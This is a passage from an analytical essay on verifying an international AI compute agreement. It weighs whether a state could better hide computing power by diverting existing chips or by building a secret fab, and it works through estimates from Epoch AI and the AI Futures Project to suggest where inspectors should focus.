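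A more serious problem is that Astral Codex Ten applies the same percentage to two different totals. It first says that governments could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips, then that the United States could be confident of the location of at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. If it still had a tenth when the deal began, a hoard of 1.4 percent of the world's total would be 14 percent of China's, and the United States could locate only the other 86 percent. The quoted range supports the worldwide claim much better than the one about China.

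The range may also be too low. The diverted or missing chips that Epoch AI documented come to about 1.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which matches the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is more than twice that. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those chips reached China over several years and under weaker controls, and some are presumably in ordinary data centres that an agreement would bring under inspection. Still, the AI Futures Project's estimate assumes competent American enforcement, and the record gives little reason to expect it.

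*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of topics for further research, says that many members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Larsen thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably and find new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one co-author said the team had combined a model of AI progress with a model of "black sites" (hidden computing sites), and that it wasn't obvious how a long pause would turn out.

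### Which source gives more

The AI Futures Project's range covers chips that a state holds when the deal begins, so it excludes chips from a secret fab that opens later. For new chips, the plan as Astral Codex Ten describes it relies on auditors in the few factories that can make them. Astral Codex Ten calls controlling the supply easy, which is reasonable for factories the auditors know about, but a secret fab's chips would add to whatever the state had diverted.

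The next table applies the range to three possible sizes of the world's stock. The 0.75 percent column uses the share implied by the median.

| World stock when the deal begins | 0.1% diverted | 0.75% diverted | 1.4% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 20,000 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| 60 million H100e | 60,000 | 450,000 | 840,000 |
| 200 million H100e | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |

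In the base case, the best-sized fab makes an average of 390,000 H100e over its lifetime. That is more than the highest estimate of how many could be diverted from the world's stock at the end of 2025. At the median estimate of 0.75 percent of the stock, diversion would provide more chips than the fab once the stock exceeded about 52 million H100e, which would happen before the end of 2026 if the stock kept tripling every year. With a stock of 200 million H100e, diversion would provide nearly four times as many chips as the fab.

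Diversion also provides chips much sooner, since the 2,800 wspm plant would have made an average of only 150,000 H100e by five years after construction began. Hoarding chips also requires no process engineers or yield improvement. For a state that expects an agreement within a year or two, diversion looks like the better choice, and inspectors should probably put more effort into the initial count of chips than into the search for fabs.

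The balance changes if the secret project takes a long time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If chips last only five years, as the critic in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested, hoarded chips would wear out before then. Keeping 1.5 million H100e in service would then take 300,000 new ones a year, the output of a plant of about 4,300 wspm. In the base case, such a plant would have less than a 2 percent chance of staying secret through three years of construction and ten of production.

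A 1,000 wspm plant would have a 14 percent chance of lasting that long, but could keep only about 345,000 H100e in service. If chips lasted ten years, it could support twice as many. The lifetime of ordinary AI chips is worth measuring carefully because it determines whether a hoard needs a factory to replace chips that fail.

The scenario also predicts that detection will improve. One of its authors said that by 2040 they would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing private data. Without those tools, the author still thought other states would very likely detect a project of about 500,000 H100e, but was less sure. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, so an agreement shouldn't depend on them. If they arrived, they would probably threaten a secret fab more than a hoard of chips, because hundreds of people would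 have to know that the site was a fab.

A state might also start building before the agreement, when nobody is searching for undeclared fabs. The AI Futures Project's diversion effort begins only a year before the agreement, but a fab that takes three years to build would have to be started earlier to be ready on the first day. Inspectors would therefore need toolmakers' sales and service records from at least three years before the agreement, and preferably five, to find machines that had already gone to an unregistered site.
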